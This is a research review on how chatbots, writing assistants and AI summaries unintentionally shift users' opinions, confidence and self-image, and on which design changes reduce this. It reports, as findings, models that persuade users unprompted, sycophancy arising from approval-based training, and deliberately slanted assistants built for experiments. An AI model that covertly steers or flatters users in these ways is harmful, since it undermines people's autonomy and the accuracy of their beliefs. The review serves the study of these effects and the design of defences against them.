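# Design principles for limiting unintended influence of interactive AI on users' beliefs and self-concept

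## What is unintended influence, and how does it come about?

In research on interactive AI, unintended influence is a change in a user's beliefs, confidence or self-image that neither the developer nor the user intended. A person might ask a chatbot to polish a letter to the council about parking charges and become somewhat more supportive of the charges. Another might talk to it about a bad week and start to think of themselves as an anxious person. Most experiments on such changes come from human-computer interaction research, while most explanations come from social psychology, and several of those explanations are much older than the technology.

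Interactive AI covers products that generate language in response to a user: chatbots and companion apps, voice assistants, writing assistants that suggest the next few words, and the summaries that search engines place above their links. Fitness trackers and ranked news feeds also shape what users think, but they fall outside this definition because they don't compose replies.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that jobs in their field are scarce. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something. Confidence is how sure a person is of an answer, and it can rise or fall while the answer stays the same. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the person is right. Self-concept is what a person believes about their own traits, abilities and character. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*,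 Li, Song and colleagues (2026) treat it as a person's answer to "Who am I?" and stress that it keeps changing. Conversation, especially about personal matters, is one of the things that change it.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that work has become miserable and asks whether to quit. The chatbot could inform the user by listing what to consider: how long the notice period is, how many months their savings would last and what they hope to find elsewhere. It could persuade them by openly recommending that they stay until they have a new offer, and giving reasons. Or it could manipulate them by claiming, without evidence, that people who quit regret it for years, and adding that the user does not sound like someone who would cope.

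Researchers draw the line between persuasion and manipulation in different places. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful part of it, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses more on how the influence works. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously weighs, while manipulation often hides its purpose or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Under both definitions, an honest argument is legitimate and a scare tactic is manipulative. But if the argument truthfully mentions that the user has two small children, that could be either a relevant reason or a way to exploit guilt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree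 about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

Any of these replies can influence the user unintentionally. Suppose the checklist happens to open with savings and notice periods and reaches the user's hopes only at the end. The user decides that quitting would be reckless and stays, even though every line was accurate and nobody at the company wanted to keep anyone in a job. The argument could also have a side effect if the user takes the advice and concludes that they are bad at making decisions.

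Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how much weight one gives to intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition that separates purposeful from incidental manipulation: a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Many AI systems may already be covert in roughly this sense because people do not understand how they work. Unintended influence tends to be unplanned and hard to see, so someone who requires intent will not call it manipulation, but someone who thinks covertness is enough might. The label matters less for design than for law, since the user's view has changed either way.

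*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) names a related case, in which models use persuasive strategies unasked in everyday advice, where nothing particularly calls for persuasion. The study compared models' replies with what people on Reddit wrote on the same topics. People relied more on negative emotion and non-expert testimony, which may help explain why users see models as impartial. The models used emotion more when the conversation was about mental health. Because the study audited only text, it shows which strategies models use but not how much they influence readers.

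### Why no reply is free of influence

Making a chatbot neutral is difficult, and the checklist was already an attempt to do so. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) draws here on communication scholar Robert Entman's framing theory, which holds that a message shapes interpretation through its facts and also through what it makes prominent, the causes it stresses, the moral judgement it implies and its theme. Any checklist has to put something first and leave something out. Putting the user's hopes first would push the user the other way. A table with two columns of equal length would suggest that the case is evenly balanced, which it may not be, and a bare "only you can decide" might sound like a rebuff.

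Tone also contributes to unintended influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) distinguishes the influence a model can have through the arguments and positions it presents from the influence it can have through validation, tone and responsiveness. For example, "That sounds exhausting", placed above the checklist, adds no fact about the job but still favours leaving it. The paper also raises the open question of whether shifts build up over many ordinary turns.

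Even if everything influences users, the concept is still useful and gives designers no excuse, because replies differ in how far and in which direction they move people, and researchers can measure both. Designers have to decide which influence is acceptable, and compared with what. A reply that makes users more cautious than they would have been alone might still leave them less cautious than a worried parent or the first page of search results would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains one usable idea about what is acceptable in its account of rational persuasion, which is that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Users would probably want to think again if they learned that the hopes came last because of an accident of formatting, but probably not if they learned that the savings figure had changed their mind.

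### Psychological routes

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in papers from 1967 and 1972 that people often infer their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. This process, which Bem called self-perception, should matter most when inner cues are weak. For example, someone with no settled view of a charity might notice that they keep donating and infer that they approve of it. A user who sends a writing assistant's sentence under their own name could likewise infer that they hold the view it expresses.

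Bem offered the theory as a rival to cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's idea that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their views and change those views to relieve the discomfort. Both theories predict that writing an essay against one's views changes attitudes more when the writer feels free to refuse, because an essay written under orders reveals little about its writer and gives the writer little to feel uneasy about. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories to test this. Students wrote in favour of a policy that most of them opposed, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some that they were free to decline and told others to begin. Students who heard the reminder felt much freer, but it made no detectable difference to their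 attitudes afterwards. Writing the essay did change attitudes, which moved about 0.3 standard deviations further than those of students who wrote on a neutral task.

So the classic explanations look weaker than textbooks suggest, but the basic effect of writing remains, at a modest size. This gives some reason to doubt that an explicit "accept" button in a writing assistant protects users by making their choice clear. The evidence is limited because these students composed their own arguments, and accepting a machine's sentence takes far less thought.

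Describing someone to suit an audience can also change how people remember what they read about him. In 1978 E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes had people read an ambiguous description of a man and then describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. A typical passage, given in *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021), is about a man named Michael who rarely changes his mind even when he should. Writers called such a man "persistent" for an audience that liked him and "stubborn" for one that did not. They later remembered the original text as closer to what they had written, an effect psychologists call saying-is-believing. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that the bias appeared even when writers were first asked to recall the text two weeks later, and that it disappeared if they never produced the message.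 Wagner and Echterhoff argue that social influence on memory can arise incidentally in this way, without intention or awareness on either side.

The effect depends on conditions that matter for AI. Echterhoff and colleagues found no bias when the audience failed to recognise the man from the description, or when writers addressed an out-group, and trust in the audience's judgement accounted for the difference. Later work, reviewed by Higgins and colleagues, found that people paid to slant their descriptions slanted them more but showed no memory bias. A chatbot might count as an out-group, in which case users would adapt their wording to it without coming to believe what they wrote. But out-group audiences produced the full effect when they had relevant expertise and several of them agreed, and many users treat a chatbot as an expert.

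All this seems to come from a sense of *shared reality*, the perception that someone else has the same feelings or beliefs about something. Curtis Hardin and Higgins argued in 1996 that when another person shares an impression, it starts to feel like the truth rather than a private impression. Higgins and colleagues describe a study in which pairs of strangers discussed ambiguous pictures online. Those who felt more shared reality with their partner were also more certain of what was going on in the pictures, even after the analysis controlled for how similar or responsive the partner seemed. Remarks such as "I was thinking the same thing!" were associated with this feeling. A chatbot that agrees readily can keep producing such remarks. The study measured shared reality but did not manipulate it, so it cannot establish that shared reality caused the certainty. Greater certainty also does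 not mean that people interpreted the pictures more accurately.

Self-concept can also change through a separate process, in which people see themselves as they imagine others see them. Cooley (1902), in *The Looking-Glass Self*, divided this experience into three parts: imagining how one appears to another person, imagining that person's judgement, and a feeling such as pride or mortification. Reviewing a century of later research, Wallace and Tice (2012), in *Reflected Appraisal through a 21st-Century Looking Glass*, stress that self-views follow what people think others think of them, which may differ from what others actually think. The process is mostly automatic. In one experiment, students rated themselves more negatively after a cue that brought to mind a disapproving authority, the Pope or their head of department, though neither had expressed any view of them. Whether a chatbot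 holds an opinion of its user may therefore matter less than one would expect, provided that the user reads one into its replies. People with low self-esteem are more susceptible than others. People also project their existing self-image onto others, so a match between self-image and perceived opinion is weak evidence that the opinion shaped the self-image unless experimenters assigned the feedback at random, as many have.

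### How influence enters a product

A language model picks up habits of emphasis from its training text, and later training can add habits that nobody chose. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning (further training on sample replies) with persuasive material on harmless topics only, a model became more inclined to persuade unprompted on controversial and harmful ones. Steering models toward particular character traits did not reliably have this effect. The finding concerns what the model writes. Developers also train models on people's approval, and because people tend to like agreement, this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant.

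A chatbot's personality can influence users in both intended and unintended ways. Li and colleagues trace a model's apparent traits to its training data and prompts, and note that designers often deliberately add more to make a chatbot seem human and keep people talking. Users who never change the settings get the default personality. Designers may well have planned its warmth. They are less likely to have planned for users to describe their own personalities as closer to the chatbot's after talking with it about personal topics, as Li and colleagues found.

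Layout can have the same effect without a language model. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, notes that fitness apps count steps largely because phones can do so fairly accurately, and that users then come to equate step counts with fitness. Osler quotes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that "step counts are not the same as health". Photo software that sets pictures of family Christmases to sentimental music can suggest a loving family, partly because nobody photographed the family's arguments. The equivalent decisions in a chatbot or search page, which an engineer may make based on screen space, are how long the answer is, whether one answer appears or several, and how far down the sources appear.

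### Four questions to put to a study

An experiment may record a change in people's beliefs, attitudes, confidence or self-concept, or only in the text they write with the AI's help. That text can change even when their opinions do not. Audits such as Poungpeth's measure model outputs, so they cannot show how users are affected.

The measured size of an influence depends on what it is compared with. In the essay experiment, students who freely chose to argue for the policy moved toward it by 1.00 point on average. Those who wrote on the neutral task moved by 0.47, so roughly half of the raw change had nothing to do with the essay's content. Compared with students who were instructed to write the same essay, the difference was 0.03. The same data therefore yield a large effect, a moderate one or none. The usual baseline in AI research is a no-AI control, a group that does the same task without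 AI. It measures something different from a comparison between two versions of a chatbot, and designers usually need both.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that people who cannot see an influence can neither consent to it nor easily resist it. Asking users whether they were influenced is the simplest test, but a "no" is weak evidence, because people have limited insight into where their opinions come from and tend to supply a plausible explanation instead. Comparing groups can detect a shift that no participant reports.

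Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the essay, so their study doesn't show whether any change lasted. Some social effects persist. Wallace and Tice describe an experiment in which women met an experimenter whose T-shirt promoted tolerance of different body sizes. The women felt better about themselves around the same experimenter a week later, when the shirt was plain. Claims about how AI affects people over years are still forecasts. In *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Mayer (2025) expects changes to personality, including self-concept, based partly on how people changed with earlier technologies. Mayer proposes that psychologists classify the ways people use AI and track each against measures of personality.

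## How do AI suggestions and summaries change opinions, and what can be changed in their design?

Early experiments on biased autocomplete dealt with small matters such as film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, extended this work to public issues, and most later work builds on their findings. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant running on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The suggestion appeared in grey, letter by letter, and writers could accept it one word at a time with the tab key. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other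 that it is bad.

People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone, according to 500 judges who labelled the posts sentence by sentence. Their opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. That is a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

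Laziness explains part of the change in the posts, since people who finished quickly echoed the assistant most. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still tended to favor its side. On average, writers composed 63% of their sentences without help, and a quarter of writers accepted no suggestions. Persuasion by argument doesn't seem to explain all of the change either. If the suggestions had persuaded people gradually, the posts should have moved toward the assistant's side as they went on, but they favored that side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues think self-perception may have played a part, with writers inferring their opinions from what they had just written, but they could not establish the mechanism.

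Few writers noticed the slant. Of those who probably agreed with the assistant to begin with, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues shows more about what a slanted assistant can do than about what an ordinary one does. The researchers wanted a strong slant, but when they put an instruction only at the start of the text, the model followed writers who argued firmly for the other side. They therefore inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Without that second instruction, autocomplete might well suggest text that matches the user's existing opinion.

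### The 2026 follow-up

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Naaman had also worked on the first experiment. Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports 2,582 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which people wrote short essays on issues such as standardised testing in education and the death penalty. One participant, asked whether the death penalty should be illegal, typed "In my view", and the assistant finished the sentence by saying it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

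On a five-point scale, people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favored than people who did not. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the shift appeared across topics and political leanings and was larger than the shift from reading prepared arguments.

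That last comparison fits the idea that people persuade themselves by writing, which is roughly the explanation Digital Watch gives. But Science News reports that people who accepted none of the suggestions also changed their opinions. Perhaps they had argued with the suggestions in their own words, or the suggestions had framed the issue for them. Requiring users to approve each suggestion would therefore not protect these people.

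Telling people before or after the task to be careful because the AI was biased did not protect them either. Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". The failure of the later warning is more surprising, because by then people knew which text to distrust and could have gone back over their answer.

### When the text changes more than the writer

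An assistant can misrepresent people even if their opinions don't change. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to respond to political proposals. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph from the rating, the list or the full text, and participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

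When they wrote with AI, the same writers came across as more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (by 7.8) and much more informative (by 23.4). They also seemed more alike, which researchers call homogenization. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded hesitant gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than 3.

The writers could have prevented this, but they edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%, although most disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme. To test whether people simply didn't realise what was happening, Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a version. The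 warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred.

Just over half of the people who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The model may have expressed something they had struggled to put into words, in which case readers got a less accurate impression from the unaided paragraph than from the AI's. Or the writers may have begun to mistake a sharper version of their view for the one they originally held. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appear to others, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

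Either way, the distortion affects readers. In a later experiment with almost 8,000 people, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' own opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones did. Paragraphs that the AI had distorted little had no detectable advantage. A councillor who receives that letter about parking charges may therefore see a firmer view than the writer holds, and be more persuaded by it than by the writer's own words.

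*AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which AI tools that rewrote social media posts consistently nudged them toward one side of a debate, even when instructed to preserve the meaning.

### Summaries that come first

People who only read a summary can't infer their opinion from something they have written, so a summary must influence them in a different way. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. They asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. Participants read the seller's description first, then the AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. After each step they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers made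 a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing only its judgements, such as changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up".

On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction, but the effect depended heavily on whether people read it before or after the reviews. The researchers' statistical model implies that a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.6 when it came after. A positive summary raised them by about 0.3 points before the reviews and 0.2 after. Some of the gap between negative and positive summaries may be due to the limits of the scale, because attitudes probably have more room to fall than to rise when people have just read a seller's description.

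Reviews had about the same effect in either position, and when the reviews and summary disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. So reading the reviews can correct a first impression from a summary. But many people don't read on, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that users click fewer links when an AI summary appears above them.

Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. The summary affected their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it above the reviews in under 16%. They were ranking helpfulness, which is not quite the same as influence, since a summary could sway someone without helping them. But many participants were openly sceptical of the summaries, and their ratings still moved in the summaries' direction. If so, making people trust AI less may do little good, which would fit with the failure of the warnings in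 the autocomplete experiments.

These effects would probably differ in size in search or news, because real summaries are usually milder than the ones in this experiment. An opinion about bin bags (another of the four products) is also presumably easier to change than one about the death penalty.

### After the AI is gone

Political questions have no agreed right answers, so it is difficult to call a shift in opinion an error. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with right answers. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and diagnosed a fictitious disease according to which colour was more common. Some of them also saw a label, supposedly from an AI, that read "positive" or "negative". The label was correct except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong and anyone who looked closely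 could see the mistake.

In an experiment with 199 people, those who worked with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the AI was removed, people who had worked with it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the others. Those who had worked with the AI also tended to extend its error to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never given advice.

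Vicente and Matute then tested whether doing the task alone first would protect people, and found that it didn't. One group of 99 people classified 40 samples unaided and got 7% of the critical ones wrong. Their error rate rose to 37% once they had the biased AI's advice, the same as in the group that started with the AI. After the AI was removed, that second group's error rate was 33%. About four-fifths of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing mistakes was evidently not enough to stop people from following it.

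These people had practised alone, but once the AI was on, they saw its label alongside each sample. A stricter design makes users commit to an answer on every item before they see the AI's. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in two of the three main experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which were part of a series with 1,401 participants in total.

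In one of them, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The first 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, slightly above the correct 50%. An image-recognition model trained on their answers amplified this bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people then did the task with this model. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could change their mind. Their *first* answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the model. This rose to 56.3% when they worked with it, and reached 61.4% by the last block of trials. The model's bias had therefore influenced their judgement even though they gave these answers before seeing the model's answer on each trial.

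This drift did not appear when people took the model's place in the chain. Part of the difference came from whether participants thought the answers were from a person or an AI. They picked up less of the model's bias when the researchers presented it as another person, and they picked up some bias from people's answers, where there had been none, when those answers were labeled as an AI's. Designers can't honestly present their product as a person, but the result suggests that advertising a system as highly intelligent makes users more likely to pick up its errors.

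Even brief exposure to AI output that contains no advice can have an effect. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants chose the white man as the most likely financial manager from six faces 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

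In one sense all this is ordinary learning, which can make people's judgments better or worse. In another experiment, people estimated the share of dots moving to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one made their own estimates more biased. The two effects were about equally large, yet people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. An interface that blocked this learning altogether would also block the useful part, so there is a strong case for correcting the model's bias instead.

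It is unclear how long these effects last. Vicente and Matute write about long-term influence, but their unaided phase came directly after the assisted one. Glickman and Sharot say the duration needs further research.

### A debate that changed few minds

Not every encounter with an AI shifts opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2026), Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 266 participants one of 50 controversial topics. Participants rated their opinion and wrote down their reasons. Two groups then spent at least ten minutes debating OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue the opposite view. A third group read a static statement of the opposite view and could search the web.

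On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points among people who debated the standard chatbot and 0.75 among people who read the statement. The difference, 0.12 after adjusting for topic, could easily be chance (p = 0.48). A chatbot with access to the user's background and opinions was hardly more persuasive. The model's own position changed much more, by 1.2 points in the standard version and about 1.5 in the personalised one. Most of that change was toward the user's position, which is largely why the two sides ended up closer together.

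This is weaker evidence against influence than it looks. The comparison group also read an opposing argument, so the study measures the added effect of a debate over a written statement and provides little evidence about the effect of AI compared with no AI. The margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to almost +0.5 points, and the upper end is about as large as the shift that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. The researchers counted movement in either direction as change, so their measure combines persuasion with backlash and inconsistency. The opponent also kept conceding, which made the debate a weak test of participants' convictions.

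Some of the contrast is probably real, though. A user in a debate can argue back and knows that the other side wants to change their mind, whereas autocomplete looks like help with typing. Jiang and colleagues' participants also wrote down their opinion and reasons at the start. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately did not ask for opinions beforehand, because stating a view might commit people to it. If such commitment makes opinions more stable, designers could use it, but Jiang and colleagues asked everyone to write first, so they could not measure its effect.

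### What a designer can change

Changing the order of material has the most direct support. Wang and colleagues tested it on people and found that placing reviews before the summary greatly reduced the summary's effect. But a summary saves little time once the reader has read the reviews. So far, they have only proposed compromises, such as linking each claim to the reviews behind it or flagging a summary that departs from the overall ratings.

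Showing AI advice only when the user asks for it is a less promising change. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they were free to leave unanswered. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to this advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether people requested it or it simply appeared. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped somewhat, but people still declined to answer far less often than they did without AI. These were questions of fact, and someone who asks for help with an opinion piece might behave differently. Jakesch and colleagues kept the pause before an autocomplete suggestion at about a second and a half for everyone, so their experiment did not test whether a longer pause would give writers more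 room to form a thought.

The effect of the range of suggestions is mostly untested. Benharrak, Zindulka and Buschek (2024) point out in *Deceptive Patterns of Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* that an interface can favour a view by putting it at the top of a list or by showing only one suggestion at a time. Their paper is conceptual and involved no users. The obvious remedy is to offer suggestions from more than one side, but no group in the study by Jakesch and colleagues received them. A model could do well on tests of political balance, which assess its answers as a whole, and still show each writer only one side in a given sitting.

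An AI agent's preference can strongly influence even specialists. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the analysis of what causes what in data) analyse data with the help of an AI agent and then make a policy recommendation. At four points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent had made an honest case for a reasonable option each time, so checking its statements for accuracy would not have revealed the problem. It would be useful to test an agent that explains both options with equal care and recommends neither.

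Developers can also change the text that the model produces. Röttger and colleagues first added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, which did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. They then had the model write several versions and used two other models, trained on readers' ratings, to select the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but 49% of writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, compared with 59% without the selection step. The selected paragraphs also had less of the confidence and clarity that writers had welcomed. A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its text would probably conclude that the selection step had made the assistant worse.

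Giving the model more to work from also reduced distortion. Across all the qualities that readers scored on a 100-point scale, the average distortion was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, and about 5 or 6 when it had the writer's full paragraph. This is the best evidence for letting users write first, but it concerns only the effect on the text.

It is much less certain that writing first also protects the writer's *opinion*. Naaman turns to AI only after writing down some thoughts, so that at least the seed of the idea is Naaman's own. This is a sensible way to keep track of where an idea came from. But practising alone did not protect Vicente and Matute's participants, and answering first on every trial, a form of cognitive forcing, did not keep Glickman and Sharot's participants from absorbing the model's bias. Both studies used perceptual tasks with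 many quick repetitions, and a person who has spent twenty minutes on a letter about parking charges may hold on to their view more firmly than someone judging their two-hundredth set of faces. None of these experiments tested this directly, which would mean giving everyone the same slanted assistant, switching it on for half of them only after they had finished a draft, and comparing the two groups' opinions afterwards.

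## How does a chatbot's personality change the way users see themselves?

A slanted writing assistant can change what people think about the death penalty. Li and colleagues tested whether an ordinary chatbot can change how people see themselves, even if it rarely comments on what they are like. Ninety-two US adults completed the experiment. They first rated how well 20 traits described them, on sliders from 0 to 100%. Twelve traits were flattering, such as cheerful, organised and loyal, and eight were unflattering, such as cranky, jealous and stingy. Participants then chatted by text with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again.

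Half of the participants chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half chose from impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. The researchers told the model to talk about the user's topic in short, natural sentences and to ignore attempts to override its instructions. They did not give it a personality, so participants talked to the model with its default personality, as most users do.

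Li and colleagues measured the chatbot's personality by having GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaging the answers. It rated itself 79% cheerful and 87% trustworthy, and no higher than 17% on any unflattering trait. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot followed almost the same pattern (r = 0.95). This supports the self-ratings less than the high correlation suggests, because any pleasant conversation partner would score high on the flattering traits and low on the others. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have been rating their general idea of an AI.

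### Measuring the shift

The study needed a single number for how far a person's self-image is from the chatbot's personality. Li and colleagues took the difference on each trait, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up all 20:

D = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₂₀ − y₂₀|

Here x₁ is the user's rating on the first trait, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and y₁ is the chatbot's. The example below uses three traits, with GPT-4o's rounded ratings for the chatbot and an invented user.

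| Trait | Chatbot | User before | Gap before | User after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Organised | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Stingy | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Distance | | | 0.51 | | 0.42 |

This user has shifted toward the AI by 0.09. If they had also come to see themselves as more organised, say 0.80, the gap on that trait would have grown to 0.12 and the total shift would have been only 0.04. So a more positive self-image doesn't always increase the measured shift, though it often will when the chatbot describes itself just as positively.

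Among people who talked about personal topics, the average distance to the chatbot across 20 traits fell from 4.188 to 3.832. That is about 1.8 points per trait on a 100-point slider, from a gap of roughly 21 points to 19. Among people who talked about impersonal topics, the distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026) after the researchers adjusted for conversation length.

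These changes are small. Across both groups, people's ratings moved up or down by an average of 7.8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, so most of the movement was not toward the chatbot. It is therefore not surprising that 33 of the 46 people in the personal group said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

Longer chats were weakly associated with larger shifts in self-image (r = 0.25). Participants could leave after five minutes, so those who stayed longer may have been the ones who were getting on well with the chatbot. Only 13 of 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the traits, so the chatbot was not simply telling people what they were like. Li and colleagues think the chatbot's wording conveyed its personality, and that people adjusted their self-image to it much as they would with a human partner.

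People who shifted more also enjoyed the conversation more. In the researchers' statistical model, becoming more like the chatbot helps people judge its traits accurately. This gives them a stronger sense of shared reality, which makes the conversation more enjoyable. But the experiment did not manipulate any of these steps, and the reverse order is at least as plausible. Someone who has just enjoyed a chat is probably in a better mood, and may therefore describe themselves as more cheerful and less cranky, which would count as a shift toward GPT-4o.

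### Toward the chatbot, or toward a nicer self?

The averages for individual traits make it hard to rule out that participants simply came away feeling better about themselves. Their self-ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, with the largest falls on hot-tempered (from 29% to 23%), cranky (32% to 26%) and stingy (35% to 29%). GPT-4o had rated itself very low on all of these, so every fall brought participants closer to it, but a better self-image would have produced the same falls.

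The two explanations make different predictions only for traits where people's initial ratings were clearly more flattering than the chatbot's. On average, this was true of four traits. Ratings for loyal and affectionate fell slightly, toward the chatbot's, while ratings for generous and organised rose slightly, away from the chatbot's. None of these average ratings changed by more than about two points, so they don't show which explanation is right.

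The personal topics may have contributed too. The list included what people were most grateful for, an accomplishment they were proud of, their most treasured memory and the best gift they had ever received. Ten minutes on such subjects might improve anyone's self-image, whoever was asking. Li and colleagues argue that the weaker result for impersonal topics rules out measurement noise as the explanation. Even if it does, it does not separate the effect of the chatbot's personality from that of the questions. To separate them, the study would have needed one group that answered the same questions without AI and another that talked to a chatbot with a different personality. If people came to see themselves as grumpier after ten minutes with a reserved and rather grumpy chatbot, a general improvement in mood could not explain the change.

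Li and colleagues modelled their chatbot experiment on *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), in which Christopher Welker and colleagues reported that people's self-descriptions became more similar after they talked to each other. Each participant talked to the three other members of a group of four. The more two partners converged, the more they enjoyed the conversation and wanted to talk again, but this depended on both of them shifting. Li and colleagues measured GPT-4o's traits only outside the conversations, so they could not tell whether it had also adapted to its users.

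Keise Izuma and K. Kakinuma then pointed out that ratings of any kind tend to converge when people give them twice, even without a conversation in between. First answers contain random error, which makes people look more different than they are. If the second answers contain less error, people seem to have grown more alike. This drop in error would also bring their ratings closer to any fixed set of traits, including a chatbot's.

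Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, had 64 people rate themselves twice, at least 24 hours apart, with no conversation in between. Their ratings converged, but those of people who had talked converged more. The extra convergence after a single conversation was modest, at 0.28 standard deviations. A student thesis supervised by Izuma, 森﨑 (2025), *自己間整合における会話要因の検証*, pooled three datasets and also found that conversation increased convergence, after adjusting for how far apart the partners had been at the start.

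The effect between people has held up under a serious challenge, though it is smaller than it appears in a simple before-and-after comparison. Researchers have not yet tested the effect of a chatbot in the same way. The impersonal group is the nearest thing to a control in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and its distance to the chatbot decreased a little under half as much as the personal group's. Because the impersonal group also talked to GPT-4o, we can't tell how much of its decrease was noise.

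Welker and colleagues also found that people moved closer to what they call the normative self-view after one conversation, while the group that did not talk showed no significant shift toward it. If talking to *anyone* brings people closer to a common standard, this could explain some of the shift toward GPT-4o, especially as GPT-4o describes itself in terms close to what most people would consider a good character.

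### Do users become more alike?

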